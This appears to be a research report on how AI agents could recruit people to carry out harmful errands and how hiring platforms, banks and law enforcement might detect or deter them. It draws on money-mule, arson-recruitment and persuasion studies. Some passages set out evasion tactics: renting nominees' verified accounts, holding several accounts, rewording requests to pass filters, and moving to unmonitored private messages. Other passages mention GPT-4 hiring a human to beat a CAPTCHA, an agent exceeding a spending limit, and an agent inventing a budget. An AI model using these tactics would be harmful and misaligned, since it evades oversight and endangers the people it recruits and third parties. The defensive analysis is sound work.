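| The New Jersey men and four others | Homes, shell companies and accounts | About 2021 to October 2024 | Nearly $700,000 in total |

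Others earned more. Christina Chapman, an Arizona woman, charged the North Koreans $176,850 for her help in one of the largest of these schemes, according to Fortune (2025).

Most of these arrangements lasted more than three years. The exception is the man in Nashville, whose part ended after about 13 months when the FBI searched his home. The dates show how long each scheme ran but not when an investigator first suspected it, so they are only a rough measure of detection time. They also cover only people who were caught. Volz, in *FBI disrupts Pyongyang revenue stream*, reports that the true scale is unclear. CrowdStrike found about two new laptop farms a day in September 2026 and thought there were many more.

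The North Korean case is only partly comparable to that of an AI agent. The identities the North Koreans used mostly had to satisfy employers, who are usually less thorough than banks. They were also people with government backing, and they needed each helper for months. An agent sending a few payments may need an account only for an afternoon, so the bank would have less activity to notice, but the helper would also earn less.

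The New Jersey accounts are the closest match. If the two men opened the accounts under their real names, the banks identified their customers correctly, and the money still flowed for years. When the authorities seized 29 accounts linked to the scheme, the accounts held only tens of thousands of dollars because almost all the money had already left. The records were much more useful for convicting the men, who received nine years and nearly eight years in prison.

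### Hiring someone to pass the check

An agent can get around identity checks meant to make hiring harder if it can hire one person to pass the check. It can then use the new account to hire others. In the GPT-4 test, the model similarly hired a human to solve a puzzle meant to keep machines out. Better forgery detection doesn't help, because the person in front of the camera is showing their own face and passport.

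People already offer to pay for other people's verified accounts. One advert in the RentAHuman sample offered $150 in digital currency for each verified financial account and attracted 35 applications. Other adverts offered $3 to $5 in digital currency for joining an exchange through a referral link and completing its identity check. These smaller payments can't be treated as the price of a rented account, because the clients may have wanted only the referral bonus and let the worker keep the account.

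None of this proves that the circle works. Clients on the site had filled fewer than 1 per cent of the places they advertised, and there is no record of anybody handing over a $150 account. Mehta and Deshkumar attribute the account-fraud adverts to human operators using automation, not to agents acting alone. The applicants may also have hoped to cheat the client. A nominee is the legal customer, so they can usually change the password and keep the balance, and an agent can hardly sue them. The North Koreans faced the same risk, yet they received most of the salaries in the cases above.

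The FBI's October 2026 warning is better evidence that people will accept such work. According to Help Net Security, the FBI said that North Korean operatives increasingly pay Americans to appear on camera, verify fake identities and lend their online accounts, and that they "strategically target those under financial stress".

If the $150 offer reflects the usual price of an account, the earlier argument for payment checks is much weaker. In that example, the risk that a payment firm would block the agent's only account halved the agent's chance of success. If the agent has three accounts, each with an even chance of staying open, there is an 87.5 per cent chance that at least one will, and the agent's overall chance of success rises from 43 to about 76 per cent. The two extra accounts would cost $300. This assumes that the firms don't link the accounts, which they might do if the same device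 controls all three.

How long an account stays open matters as much as its price. If a $150 account lasts for 30 errands, it adds $5 to the cost of each. If the bank closes it after three, it adds $50, which is more than the $40 errand itself. A check at account opening doesn't show who will use the account later, but if the bank asks the customer to appear on camera again after an unusual run of payments, the agent must keep its nominee available and willing.

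The circle also has a weak point at the start. Before it has an account, the agent must pay the nominee some other way, probably in coins, or persuade them to wait. Its request is also more recognisable than a request to collect a package, which looks like thousands of innocent ones, because few honest clients need a stranger to open a financial account and hand it over. A hiring platform that removed every advert for such accounts would inconvenience almost nobody and would protect the payment checks it relies on. The agent could still ask by private message, which the platform may not monitor.

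### The answer in each case

A criminal principal can pay people without an account in their own name, as criminals did for years in the North Korean cases. Cryptocurrency may be enough for one small errand. A longer campaign will probably need nominees, who must be paid and may be able to identify whoever recruited them. Identity checks are worth keeping against this kind of principal, mainly because they supply evidence and make large schemes harder to run, but they can't be relied on to stop a single $40 payment.

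An agent that exceeds an honest principal's instructions normally doesn't need to avoid identification, because it already has the principal's account. A limit on that account could prevent the payment, so an agent that hit the limit and then looked for another source of money would be a serious warning sign. RepliBench suggests that agents are getting better at the skills this would take, but it measures what they can do when asked, not whether they would do it on their own.

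An outsider who hijacks an agent can use the victim's verified account without having to fool the bank or pay a nominee. The bank can still refuse an unusual payment, and the victim can report it, as cardholders do after a theft. The account leads only to the victim, so investigators will need the agent's logs or the tasker's cooperation to find the attacker.

If nobody can reach an agent's principal, the agent can still pay small sums from a self-custodied wallet until the coins run out or nobody will accept them. There seems to be no published case of such an agent supporting itself and hiring people with its own earnings, so most would presumably run out of money. Until then, the only control that acts on the agent itself is a freeze by the coins' issuer. To pay people who insist on ordinary money, the agent needs a nominee, whom the police may be able to question.

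## Do people act differently when they know an AI is asking?

An AI agent that needs a nominee or a courier has to find a person who will agree to do it. The case for disclosure rests on the assumption that some people who would help a human client will refuse an AI, or at least ask it harder questions. Psychologists and economists have tested parts of this assumption, though mostly with small sums and artificial tasks.

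### How often people refuse to cheat for someone else

In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) measured how readily people ask for dishonesty and how often others carry it out. In the basic task, participants saw ten die rolls and reported them, earning from one cent for a reported one to six cents for a reported six. About 95 per cent of those who reported their own rolls were honest. Others left the reporting to a simple program. About 75 per cent of those who had to write a rule for each number asked for honest reports, while about 15 per cent of those who only had to set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" chose full accuracy.

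People asked for more cheating when they could do so without saying it explicitly. Similarly, a shopkeeper who tells an agent to get a package by Friday, whatever it takes, may never have to think about the agent forging an authorisation.

Köbis and colleagues had other participants write instructions in plain English, then gave those instructions to new people. In the die task, 975 participants each reported rolls for several strangers and could earn up to 50 cents by matching what a stranger wanted. In a second task, 869 participants reported strangers' income for a mock tax that went to the Red Cross. In the two tasks, people followed about 25 to 40 per cent of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, although refusing could cost them their bonus. Four AI models followed about 60 per cent of such instructions in the tax task and about 95 per cent in the die task. Those models date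 from 2023 and 2024, so current ones may behave differently.

A tasker may therefore be the first party in the chain to object. But these figures don't show how people act when they know an AI is asking, because participants knew that people had written the instructions. The refusal rates are also too low to stop an agent that can keep asking. If one person in four accepts, asking ten people gives the agent a 94 per cent chance of finding at least one helper.

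Older experiments suggest that many people comply even when they can see who gets hurt. In *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary*, an experimenter told 40 participants to pass on orders to shock another person. On average they passed on 82 per cent of those orders. Twelve said they had deliberately disobeyed on some trials, ten of them to spare the victim. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) combined 21 versions of Stanley Milgram's 1960s obedience experiments, in which an experimenter told people to give a stranger what they believed were increasingly severe shocks. Of 740 participants, 43.6 per cent continued to the maximum voltage.

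### Adding the AI label

*AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures* (Suri, Gächter and Kube, 2026) is the clearest recent test of whether people obey a rule differently when told that an AI chose it. In the experiment, 977 Americans each saw 20 coins that vanished one per second. They could press a button at any time and keep the remaining coins, worth ten cents each. A rule told them to wait until a sign changed. Waiting cost them $1.20 and neither helped nor harmed anyone else. Some participants read that ChatGPT had chosen the rule, and others that another user of the recruitment website had. Almost the same share obeyed in each group. With roughly 490 people per group, the experiment could have missed a true difference of about six percentage points, but probably not a much larger one.

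Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023), in *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, provide earlier evidence about dishonest advice. Their 1,817 participants rolled a die in private and were paid more for reporting higher numbers. Honest reports would average 3.5. People who received no advice averaged 3.98. Those who read advice to cheat from GPT-J, a small language model, averaged 4.59 when they didn't know the source and 4.61 when they knew it was an AI. Advice to be honest made no difference, whether a person or the AI wrote it.

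The group that didn't know the source had read that there was a 50 per cent chance it was an AI, which could have hidden an effect of disclosure. However, participants who knew the advice came from an AI behaved much like those who knew it came from a person. The statistical uncertainty is a more serious limit, because the results are compatible with the label having removed up to about 40 per cent of the advice's effect. Still, *The corruptive force of AI-generated advice* (2021) had already found that advice from an even older model, GPT-2, increased cheating when people knew its source.

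Four experiments published in 2023, with about 1,700 participants in total, suggest instead that people follow an AI's instructions less than a person's. In the first, participants played a personnel officer recommending a pay cut for a single parent. After they proposed a figure, a supervisor told them to cut $4,151, saying that single parents miss more work. Participants then moved less from their own figure towards the supervisor's if the supervisor was an AI than if it was a person. The fourth experiment repeated the comparison with what participants believed was a real person's bonus, and again they followed the AI less.

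| Task | Participants | When people knew the source was an AI | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeying a costly, pointless rule (Suri and colleagues) | 977 | 64.3% obeyed | 63.9% obeyed a human's rule |
| Reporting a die roll after advice to cheat (Leib and colleagues) | 1,817, in nine groups | Average report 4.61 | 4.59 with the source undisclosed |
| Cutting a single parent's pay | 491 | Moved 24% of the way | 31% for a human supervisor |
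| Cutting a partner's bonus | 320 | Moved 29% of the way | 40% for a human supervisor |

In the supervisor experiments, the AI label reduced compliance by about a quarter, with effects that are small by the usual statistical standard (0.24 and 0.29 standard deviations). The 2026 result agrees with the advice experiments, but it doesn't overturn the supervisor experiments, because nobody suffered when people obeyed ChatGPT's rule.

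An AI label may also change who takes the job and how well they do it. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* describes earlier work by Cohn and colleagues in which people cheated about three times as much when dealing with a machine as with a person, and dishonest people preferred to deal with machines. If the same happens on hiring sites, an AI label could put off honest taskers and attract people who plan to fake the work. Faked work would harm an honest shopkeeper, but it would help someone being tracked by a stalker's AI agent if, for example, the tasker made up a number plate.

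### Why the findings differ

Whether people comply less with an AI than with a human seems to depend more on whether the request harms an identifiable person than on whether it is advice or an order. Suri and colleagues' rule was an order, and people obeyed it just as often when it came from ChatGPT. Somebody who wants to inflate a die roll is looking for an excuse, and Leib and colleagues found that participants shifted about as much responsibility onto an AI adviser as onto a human one. But an instruction from a computer is a poor justification for hurting someone, and a person who has to cut a single parent's pay may be looking for a reason not to.

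Most errands are more like the die roll than the pay cut, because the tasker wants the money and never meets the person who might be harmed. If so, labeling a request as coming from an AI would make little difference to someone forwarding parcels and a bigger difference to someone following a woman home.

The supervisor experiments also suggest that the impression of a mind matters. Participants were no more likely to follow a human supervisor described as lacking empathy and foresight than to follow the AI. Giving the AI a human voice and supposed emotions didn't raise compliance, but *Employees Adhere Less to Moral Behavior Advice from AI Supervisors* (Xu, Zhao and Yu, 2024) found a benefit from making an AI more humanlike when it asked people to behave well. People followed these requests less when they came from an AI, apparently because they worried less about its opinion of them, but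 they followed a more humanlike AI more. Disclosing that an agent is an AI might therefore reduce compliance less if the agent has a name and a friendly manner, though none of these experiments involved requests to run criminal errands.

Familiarity with AI may also explain part of the disagreement. The AI supervisor was an invented program called CompNet, whereas most participants in 2026 would have known ChatGPT. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026), 187 people rated GPT-4's answers to moral dilemmas about as useful as those of a *New York Times* columnist. On a site where agents are normal clients, taskers may soon barely notice an AI label.

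The stakes were tiny in all the experiments with money. Köbis and colleagues' die task offered a bonus of at most 50 cents, and the coins were worth $2. A $40 errand gives people more reason to accept, but a real risk of arrest gives them more reason to refuse, so it isn't obvious how higher stakes would change the results. The participants resemble taskers more than students would, because most came from websites where people do small online tasks for pay. But they knew they were in a study, and probably assumed the researchers wouldn't let anything terrible happen.

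None of these experiments offered people a paid real-world errand that could harm a third party and varied whether they knew the client was an AI. A hiring platform could test something close to this without hurting anyone by advertising a job that breaks its rules, such as collecting a parcel in someone else's name, with a researcher playing that person. Half of the taskers would see a label saying that the client is an AI. Once someone accepted, the platform would stop the job, pay them and explain the test. It should count reports as well as refusals, because when someone only refuses a job, others can still accept it.

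### One acceptance is enough

Even if 99 people in 100 would refuse a harmful errand, an AI agent that asks 300 people has about a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of finding at least one who accepts.

If an AI label reduced willingness by a quarter, as it reduced compliance in the supervisor experiments, the agent's chance of finding a willing person would fall only to about 90 per cent. To reduce that chance to 50 per cent, the label would have to cut willingness by more than three-quarters, to about one person in 430. Nothing in the published experiments suggests an effect that large.

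The calculation assumes that people decide independently. Suppose that half of all harmful errands are so obviously wrong that nobody would accept them, while 2 per cent of people would accept each of the others. The average refusal rate is still 99 in 100, but the agent's chance of success with a randomly chosen errand is only about 50 per cent, and asking more people would barely raise it. The agent would do better to reword the obviously wrong requests so that they look harmless, which would also get them past a platform's filter.

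### When people who refuse also report

A refusal leaves the agent free to ask the next person, whereas a report can stop it. Suppose the agent asks people one at a time and the platform suspends it at the first report. If each person accepts with probability *q* and reports with probability *r*, the chance that someone accepts before anyone reports is

*q* / (*q* + *r*) × [1 − (1 − *q* − *r*)ⁿ]

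where *n* is the number of people the agent is prepared to ask. With *q* at 1 per cent and *n* at 300, the results are as follows.

| Share of refusers who report | Chance that someone accepts first |
|---|---|
| None | 95% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% |
| 1 in 20 | 17% |
| 1 in 10 | 9% |

Even a little reporting lowers the agent's chance of success far more than the label did. If just one in a hundred people who refuse reports the request, that chance falls by almost half, even though people are no less willing to accept. The reporting rates are invented, because these experiments measured whether people complied, not whether those who refused told anyone.

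The benefit of reporting also depends on how quickly the platform acts. If one refuser in ten reports the request but the agent reaches another 50 people before the platform acts, the agent's chance of finding someone who accepts rises from 9 to about 45 per cent. An advert that 300 people see at once is worse, because someone may accept before the first report arrives. But the platform could expect about 30 reports, and if the errand is for the following day and the fee is in escrow, it can still cancel the job and warn the person who accepted.

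If one person in a thousand wrongly reports a harmless errand, a platform that suspends clients after a single report will stop about 26 per cent of harmless errands shown to 300 people. Waiting for a second report reduces that to about 4 per cent, but raises the harmful agent's chance of success from 9 to about 18 per cent. A sensible compromise would be to pause the job after one report and suspend the client only after a second report or a moderator's review.

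For this to work, people must be able to report a job they haven't taken from the advert or message itself, in a few seconds. The report should automatically include the text, the time and the client's account, so that the client can't delete the evidence. Most people who pass over an advert never read it closely enough to be suspicious, so the platform might also ask people who open a job but don't take it if anything seemed wrong. A small reward for confirmed reports would encourage them to answer, though it would also attract people who report everything.

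When an agent sends private messages or moves between sites, people need a way to report it outside any one platform. Mobile customers in Britain and the US can already forward scam texts to a shared number, 7726. A similar service for suspicious job offers could pass reports to hiring sites and payment firms. It would work much better if each offer included a credential identifying the agent's operator, and not just a statement that the client is an AI, because reports from different sites could then count against the same client.

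## Does liability deter a person who sees only one part?

People have to recognise an errand as harmful before they can report it or be deterred by the law from doing it. A tasker who sees only one harmless-looking piece of a plan may not expect to be punished.

AI agents haven't been hiring people long enough for anyone to measure directly whether liability deters the people they hire, but criminals and spies have recruited strangers online for years. Their recruits include people who moved stolen money, people who set fires for Russia, and two women who said they thought they were filming a prank. Some of these recruits were arrested, and some received long sentences. To show that the law deterred anyone, researchers would need evidence that people turned down jobs because they feared it, or that recruitment fell where prosecutions rose.

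### Money mules

A money mule moves the proceeds of crime through their own account for a criminal. *Lived experiences of money muling* (Jeffreson, Pickles and colleagues, 2026), a study for the UK Home Office, cites a national poll that described three such jobs. Only 18 per cent of respondents correctly said that all three were illegal, and only 12 per cent of those aged 16 to 24 did. In one of the jobs, a woman gives an organisation access to her bank account for £5,000 plus commission. About as many people thought this was legal (36 per cent) as illegal (37 per cent).

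Many mules come from the age group that did worst. Professional Security reports that a UK fraud database recorded 17,286 suspected mule cases in the first half of 2023, and that 64 per cent involved people aged 30 or under. According to Irish Tech News, most mule accounts in Ireland belong to people aged 18 to 24, and some cases involve children as young as 14. In a survey reported by TechCentral.ie, 30 per cent of Irish people aged 18 to 24 said that a recruiter had approached them or someone they knew.

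Jeffreson and colleagues interviewed nine former mules, all of whom said they hadn't known the money was criminal. One said they would have refused to make their single transfer if they had known it was illegal. This suggests that the law could deter some people if they knew they were breaking it, but a former mule has an obvious reason to claim this afterwards. The researchers also had to contact 159 people to find these nine, and mules who knew what they were doing had little reason to volunteer. The interviews therefore show that some mules don't know the money is criminal, but they can't be used to estimate how many.

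Some of them could have found out. One looked up what a contractor was but didn't check whether the company was genuine. Another did check and found nothing wrong, because the recruiters had cloned a real firm's website. In a survey of 99 people who had moved money in this way, 80 per cent of the 251 activities they described began with a request from a friend, partner or relative, including people they knew only online. People asked by someone they knew had less reason to be suspicious than someone hired by a stranger.

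Only 3 per cent of the 99 said the police had arrested or charged them. Banks had closed the accounts of 13 per cent, and 30 per cent said nothing had happened to them. The sample wasn't representative, and an online survey probably misses people in prison, so the true arrest rate may be higher.

One of the interviewed mules received £500 for a £2,000 transfer. With a 3 per cent chance of arrest, the consequences would outweigh that fee only if they felt worse than losing about £16,700. Many people would probably consider a criminal record worse than that. But a longer sentence would not deter someone who thinks the transfer is legal.

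European police have run joint actions against mules since 2016. AEB's *159 arrests and 766 money mules identified in global action week* (2017) covers a single week, while The Paypers' *Europol and law enforcement authorities join forces to uncover money mules* (2020) and European Banking Federation (2021) cover longer actions. The later figures come from the European Banking Federation's *2 469 money mules arrested in worldwide crackdown against money laundering* (2022) and *Paper trail ends in jail time for 1013 money mules*. The last title is misleading because 1013 is the number of arrests.

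| Action | Mules identified | Recruiters identified | Arrests | Arrests per 100 mules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One week in November 2017 | 766 | 59 | 159 | 21 |
| September to November 2020 | 4,031 | 227 | 422 | 10 |
| September to November 2021 | 18,351 | 324 | 1,803 | 10 |
| September to November 2022 | 8,755 | 222 | 2,469 | 28 |
| June, October and November 2023 | 10,759 | 474 | 1,013 | 9 |

The last column is a rough guide, since some of those arrested may have been recruiters. The table can't show whether the arrests deterred anyone. Arrests peaked in 2022, and police found more mules the next year, but the number they find depends on how long they look, which countries take part and how much the banks tell them.

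### Arson ordered by message

Unlike a mule, who may believe that the job is legal, someone paid to burn down a warehouse knows it is a crime, but may not know who wants it burned. Since 2022, Russian intelligence services have recruited people through messaging apps to photograph, vandalise and burn targets in Europe. *More of the Same. Russia's Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026), by ICCT, a counter-terrorism research centre in The Hague, counts 151 incidents up to February 2026 and 172 perpetrators. About 95 per cent of the perpetrators had no formal connection to Russian intelligence, and money was the most important motive.

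The pay is often low. *Responding to Russian Sabotage Financing*, which draws on a workshop held by the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that recruiters offered a few dollars for spraying graffiti, $400 for putting up a camera and up to $10,000 for a murder. Cryptocurrency is the most common means of payment. Some recruits never get what they were promised. An 18-year-old who set fire to an IKEA shop in Vilnius was promised €10,000 but got only a used vehicle.

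These recruits are generally older than the typical mule. Eleven of the 172 people in ICCT's dataset were under 18, but the average age in an earlier version was 30, according to DW. *Mapping Russia's covert low-level agent networks in Europe* (Schuurman, 2026) covers 145 recruits, typically in their mid-thirties. More than a third had taken part in several operations, which gave many of them time to wonder who was paying them. The abstract of the full study, *Russia's low-level agents*, describes compartmentalised networks that seem designed to let Moscow deny involvement.

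A London case gives unusually good evidence of what recruits knew. In March 2024, Dylan Earl, who was in contact with Russia's Wagner Group on Telegram, arranged an arson attack on a warehouse that sent aid and satellite equipment to Ukraine. He offered the job to Jake Reeves, an online contact, who recruited his friend Nii Kojo Mensah. Mensah, who said Reeves had offered him £20,000, brought in two more men. According to the judge's sentencing remarks in *Rex v Dylan Earl and others* (Central Criminal Court, 2025), prosecutors accepted that only Earl knew the purpose of the fire at the time.

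ICCT puts Earl's group among the "believers" and says nearly all of them knew they were working for Russian intelligence. But the judge found that Earl's main motive was greed and that his support for Russia might have been role play. This casts some doubt on ICCT's figures for how many people knew who they were working for.

The three men who went to the warehouse to start the fire received between eight and ten years for the arson. The judge ruled that the arson's terrorist connection made their offence more serious even though they hadn't known about it, but that their ignorance limited how much it added to their sentences. She compared them to a burglar who steals a locked case without knowing it contains a patient's vital medicine. Counter Terrorism Policing's *Men who organised Russia-backed arson at London warehouse jailed* reports that Earl and Reeves received a combined 29 years.

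The men's conduct after the fire is better evidence about deterrence than these sentences are. Once Reeves and Mensah knew who was behind it, both were willing to consider more work. Reeves told a friend that the new jobs could lead to prosecution for terrorism. Earl also tried to recruit Ashton Evans, a drug dealer, to attack a wine shop in Mayfair. Evans wanted a way to do it without hurting anyone, because otherwise it would be "'terror' level serious". The possible penalty seems to have affected what kind of attack he would consider, though he later told police that he had only been stringing Earl along.

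These men had already shown they were willing to commit serious crimes, and 26 per cent of the people in ICCT's dataset had criminal records. We may not learn much from them about how a courier with no record would react to the same warning. The datasets also leave out everyone who refused. OCCRP's *‘Make a Molotov Cocktail’* quotes an Estonian security expert who calls this recruitment "trash fishing", because few people accept but trying costs very little. Nobody knows how many of those who refused were afraid of prison and how many just didn't want to burn anything down.

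RUSI argues that small penalties have failed to deter recruits, but does not measure this. In February 2026, four months after the London sentences, ICCT reported that the campaign "has not abated". Four months is too soon to judge the sentences' effect, because many incidents become public only when an investigation ends. Of the 41 incidents ICCT had added since its previous report, 29 dated from before the second half of 2025.

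### The prank at the airport

On 13 February 2017, two women at Kuala Lumpur's airport smeared VX, a nerve agent, on the face of Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader. He died on the way to hospital. Siti Aisyah, from Indonesia, and Doan Thi Huong, from Vietnam, said men posing as producers had hired them to play pranks on strangers for a video show. They had already done similar stunts in public places. Siti told Indonesian diplomats that she had received about $90 and thought the liquid was baby oil.

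Prosecutors argued that the women knew it was poison, pointing to security footage of them hurrying to the toilets to wash their hands. But police arrested Huong when she returned to the same airport two days later, which she would have been unlikely to do if she had known.

In August 2018, the judge found enough evidence for both women to answer a murder charge, which then carried a mandatory death sentence in Malaysia. Prosecutors withdrew the charge against Siti in March 2019 without giving a reason. In April, Huong pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of causing hurt by dangerous means, and she left prison in May after more than two years in custody. No court made a final ruling on what either woman had known. Four North Korean suspects had left Malaysia on the day of the killing and never stood trial.

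If the women were telling the truth, even a mandatory death sentence couldn't have deterred them, because they didn't know they were helping to kill anyone. They probably had no way to discover what the liquid was. But they knew they were putting it on a stranger's face without permission. A rule against doing that for a client would have required them to refuse, even if they fully believed the story about the video show. The case doesn't show whether prosecution reduces recruitment, especially as the men who organised the killing escaped.

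### When the recruiter is an AI agent

An AI agent could recruit people in much the same way, since the client is already remote and often anonymous. In Hvylya's *Crime as a Service*, a Dutch official says that an offer may be just a question about setting fire to something for €5,000. Krook compares the AI agent to the mastermind in a heist film, who is sometimes the only one who knows the whole plan.

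Recruiters in all three cases sometimes started with small or apparently harmless tasks. One mule interviewed by Jeffreson and colleagues went through a supposed training programme in which the transfers rose from £20 to more than £1,000. Russian recruiters often start with simple errands, then raise the pay and the risk. The women in Kuala Lumpur had practised on other strangers. An AI agent could do this too, so a hiring platform should look at the series of jobs a client gives one person as well as each advert.

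AI agents could recruit mules on a much larger scale than people can. Across the four police actions from 2020 to 2023, officers identified about 34 mules for every recruiter. Mules are probably easier for police to find than recruiters, so this ratio doesn't show how many people one recruiter can handle. But human recruiters have limited time, while an AI agent could hold thousands of conversations at once if it had the money and the platforms allowed it.

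An AI agent could also write a different lie for each person. Russian handlers wrote one for a whole group. After one arson attempt failed, they offered a bounty in a white supremacist group and falsely claimed that people of colour lived in the target house.

Arresting a human recruiter can stop the next crime, but police can't arrest an AI agent. They can arrest its principal, if they can find one, or get its accounts suspended, but another copy may be able to carry on. Warning the people it approaches therefore matters more.

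An AI agent may be at a disadvantage in recruiting people because most people don't count it as a friend. Friends, partners and relatives made most of the requests in the mule survey, and people the mules hadn't known before made only 10 per cent. But a stranger can recruit through other people's friendships. In the London case, Earl found Reeves online, and Reeves and Mensah then recruited people they knew. An agent might likewise need to persuade only one person who can recruit friends.

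### Turning ignorance into a warning

Several governments and banking groups run public campaigns to warn potential recruits. The Government of Western Australia's *Crime Stoppers anti-money laundering campaign* describes a national effort to teach people the warning signs of mule recruitment. Grey Dynamics' *Russia's "Disposable" Agents* mentions a German campaign that began in September 2025 and urges people not to become disposable agents. ICDS (2025), an Estonian defence research centre, says explaining the consequences will discourage potential recruits, but gives no data.

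There seems to be no published study showing that a campaign against money muling reduced recruitment. The closest evaluation, *Do Awareness Campaigns Reduce Financial Fraud?*, examined a mass message from a Danish bank to clients over 40 and found no significant effect on fraud. The result may not apply to mules, because the message was meant to protect potential fraud victims, who already want to avoid losing money, while potential mules want to earn it. It is still a good reason not to judge a campaign by how many people received the message.

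Campaigns might do better to emphasise the risk of losing a bank account instead of the risk of prison. Police officers told Jeffreson and colleagues that young people worried more about being refused a phone contract than about a criminal record. This was only the officers' impression, but the survey gives the approach some support, because account closures were about four times as common as arrests or charges.

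Researchers could test whether liability deters a person who sees only one part. *Understanding cybercrime involvement* (2022) showed young Dutch Instagram users three imitation mule adverts to see who would engage with them. A new study could show some users a warning about prison before the advert, others a warning about their bank account, and the rest no warning. If fewer people responded to the advert in either warned group than in the unwarned group, that would be direct evidence of deterrence.

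A notice on the job would reach people when they are deciding. Some mules had only hours or days between agreeing and making the first transfer, and recruiters contacted them constantly in the meantime. Advice from friends and relatives helped some mules stop, so the notice could suggest showing the job to someone the tasker trusts. RUSI suggests targeting campaigns around the desks where people exchange cryptocurrency for cash. Most recruits will have done the job by the time they reach a desk, although a warning there might stop them from taking another.

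People would soon ignore a notice that appeared on every job. Lawmakers could instead publish a list of suspicious features and require platforms to warn taskers when a job has one. The list could include things that a duty of care might require taskers to refuse, such as passing on money for a stranger, as well as handing over an account and putting a substance on somebody without their permission. Suppose one job in a thousand is harmful, and 60 per cent of harmful jobs but only 2 per cent of harmless ones have a listed feature. About 3 per cent of the jobs with a warning would then be harmful, compared with 0.1 per cent of all jobs.

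The list would also make it easier for prosecutors to prove suspicion if a tasker confirms that they have read a specific warning and then does the job anyway. That confirmation shouldn't automatically prove guilt, since 97 per cent of the marked jobs in this example are harmless and some taskers may not understand the warning. But publishing the list would help an agent design jobs that avoid it. A request to take one sealed box to the post office would probably get no warning, so the person carrying it would know no more than before.

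Some British police forces already give suspected mules "cease and desist" notices, which tell them that they have moved criminal money and may face prosecution if they do it again. Officers think these work, but Jeffreson and colleagues say the notices still need a full evaluation. Because forces use them inconsistently, researchers could compare how many first-time mules are caught again in areas that use the notices and in similar areas that don't.

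## Can an AI get the same help without money?

Some of Russia's recruits, like the teenager in Vilnius, did the job for a promise of money that their recruiters didn't keep. An AI agent without a working account could make the same kind of promise, or ask for help without mentioning money.

Without money, the pay *w* in the participation condition is zero, so the other benefits, *v*, must outweigh the costs on their own. An agent could try to raise *v* by offering useful work or information, companionship, praise or status in exchange. It could also appeal to a cause, promise something in the future, or threaten a harm that the person avoids by complying. Vouchers and computing credit are not included here because they work much like money.

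Lying about the task hides the risk and the moral reasons to refuse, instead of rewarding the person for accepting. The person then does something they didn't agree to do.

### People who have helped for nothing

The best-documented unpaid help comes from the AI Village, a project in which AI agents pursue open-ended goals with their own computers, internet access and a group chat that the public can join. AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* describes how four agents set out in 2025 to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people. The agents had no budget, although one of them made up a figure. On 18 June, 23 people came to a San Francisco park to hear the story.

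Strangers did several things that an agent might otherwise have paid for. The agents asked the project's staff for somebody to phone a library, and ten minutes later a visitor to the chat offered to do it. Other visitors coached the agents through CAPTCHAs, a kind of test that GPT-4 had needed a paid TaskRabbit worker to solve. Larissa Schiavo saw a tweet from the agents, volunteered to read the story aloud, and brought her own laptop and satellite internet connection.

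Schiavo writes in *PRIMARY HOPE* that she was mostly curious, but she also takes her promises seriously and wanted to set a precedent for people and AI systems cooperating when little was at stake. She then found that the agents had listed her as their "PRIMARY HOPE". She doubts that they meant to flatter her, and she was on her guard against praise, but she writes that the phrase "went straight for my ego". This is only one person's account of how praise works.

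The agents also had help from the project's staff, who told them to stop looking for a venue and pick a park, and sent someone to livestream the event. Schiavo works with a group that studies whether AI systems might deserve moral consideration, and she already knew most of the audience. She and the audience were probably among the easiest people for an AI agent to recruit.

Later, in early 2026, agents in the AI Village appealed to a cause when they tried to get a park cleaned. AI Digest's *Adopt a park and get it cleaned!*, an AI-written summary that may contain mistakes, reports 13 sign-ups, ten of them for a park in the Bronx. Nobody answered the agents' formal requests for human helpers. One volunteer said the agents' article about why parks stay dirty had caught their attention. The article offered useful information, but anyone could read it without helping, so it worked more like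 an advertisement than an exchange.

Unpaid helpers can be generous, but they tend to choose the job themselves. The first documented clean-up took place in Philadelphia, where the agents hadn't planned one. A woman who had read their articles cleaned a park there on her own initiative. She also publicised the project on Tumblr and organised a group for the Bronx event.

### How persuasive AI systems are

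None of these projects compared an AI agent with a person asking for the same thing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 people.

In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted about a non-political topic. The human persuaders included ordinary online workers, the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

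The fourth experiment was closer to a request for help. Participants talked for about ten minutes with either Claude Opus 4.6 or a professional canvasser from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus.

| Human persuaders | Outcome | Humans' effect, compared with an unrelated chat | AI's lead over the humans |
|---|---|---|---|
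| Ordinary online workers | Agreement | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Tournament's best performers | Agreement | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | Agreement | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | Agreement | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Professional canvassers | Donation from a £1 bonus | 6.6 pence | 14.7 pence |

The AI raised donations by 21.3 pence in total, more than three times as much as the canvassers did. The uncertainty range for its lead is 11.3 to 18.1 pence, so the lead is unlikely to be due to chance.

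The AI's advantage in the policy discussions seems to come from how much it wrote and how quickly. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, whereas the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it lost its lead over debaters who had practised against it. Persuasion also correlated more closely with the number of checkable claims in a conversation than with the number of accurate ones, so an agent recruiting people for a dishonest purpose might be little less persuasive if it made things up.

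About four and a half months later, the AI and the canvassers no longer had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. This would be a problem for an agent that needed somebody to lend it a bank account for a year, but hardly for one that needed a favour the same afternoon.

These results are much weaker evidence about errands, because the participants were giving away part of a small windfall to a famous charity, with almost no effort and no risk of arrest. An effect of 21 pence is little evidence that an AI could get someone to walk to the post office unpaid, let alone set fire to a warehouse. No published experiment seems to have measured how often people will do a real errand for an AI without pay, or how that changes when the errand looks suspicious.

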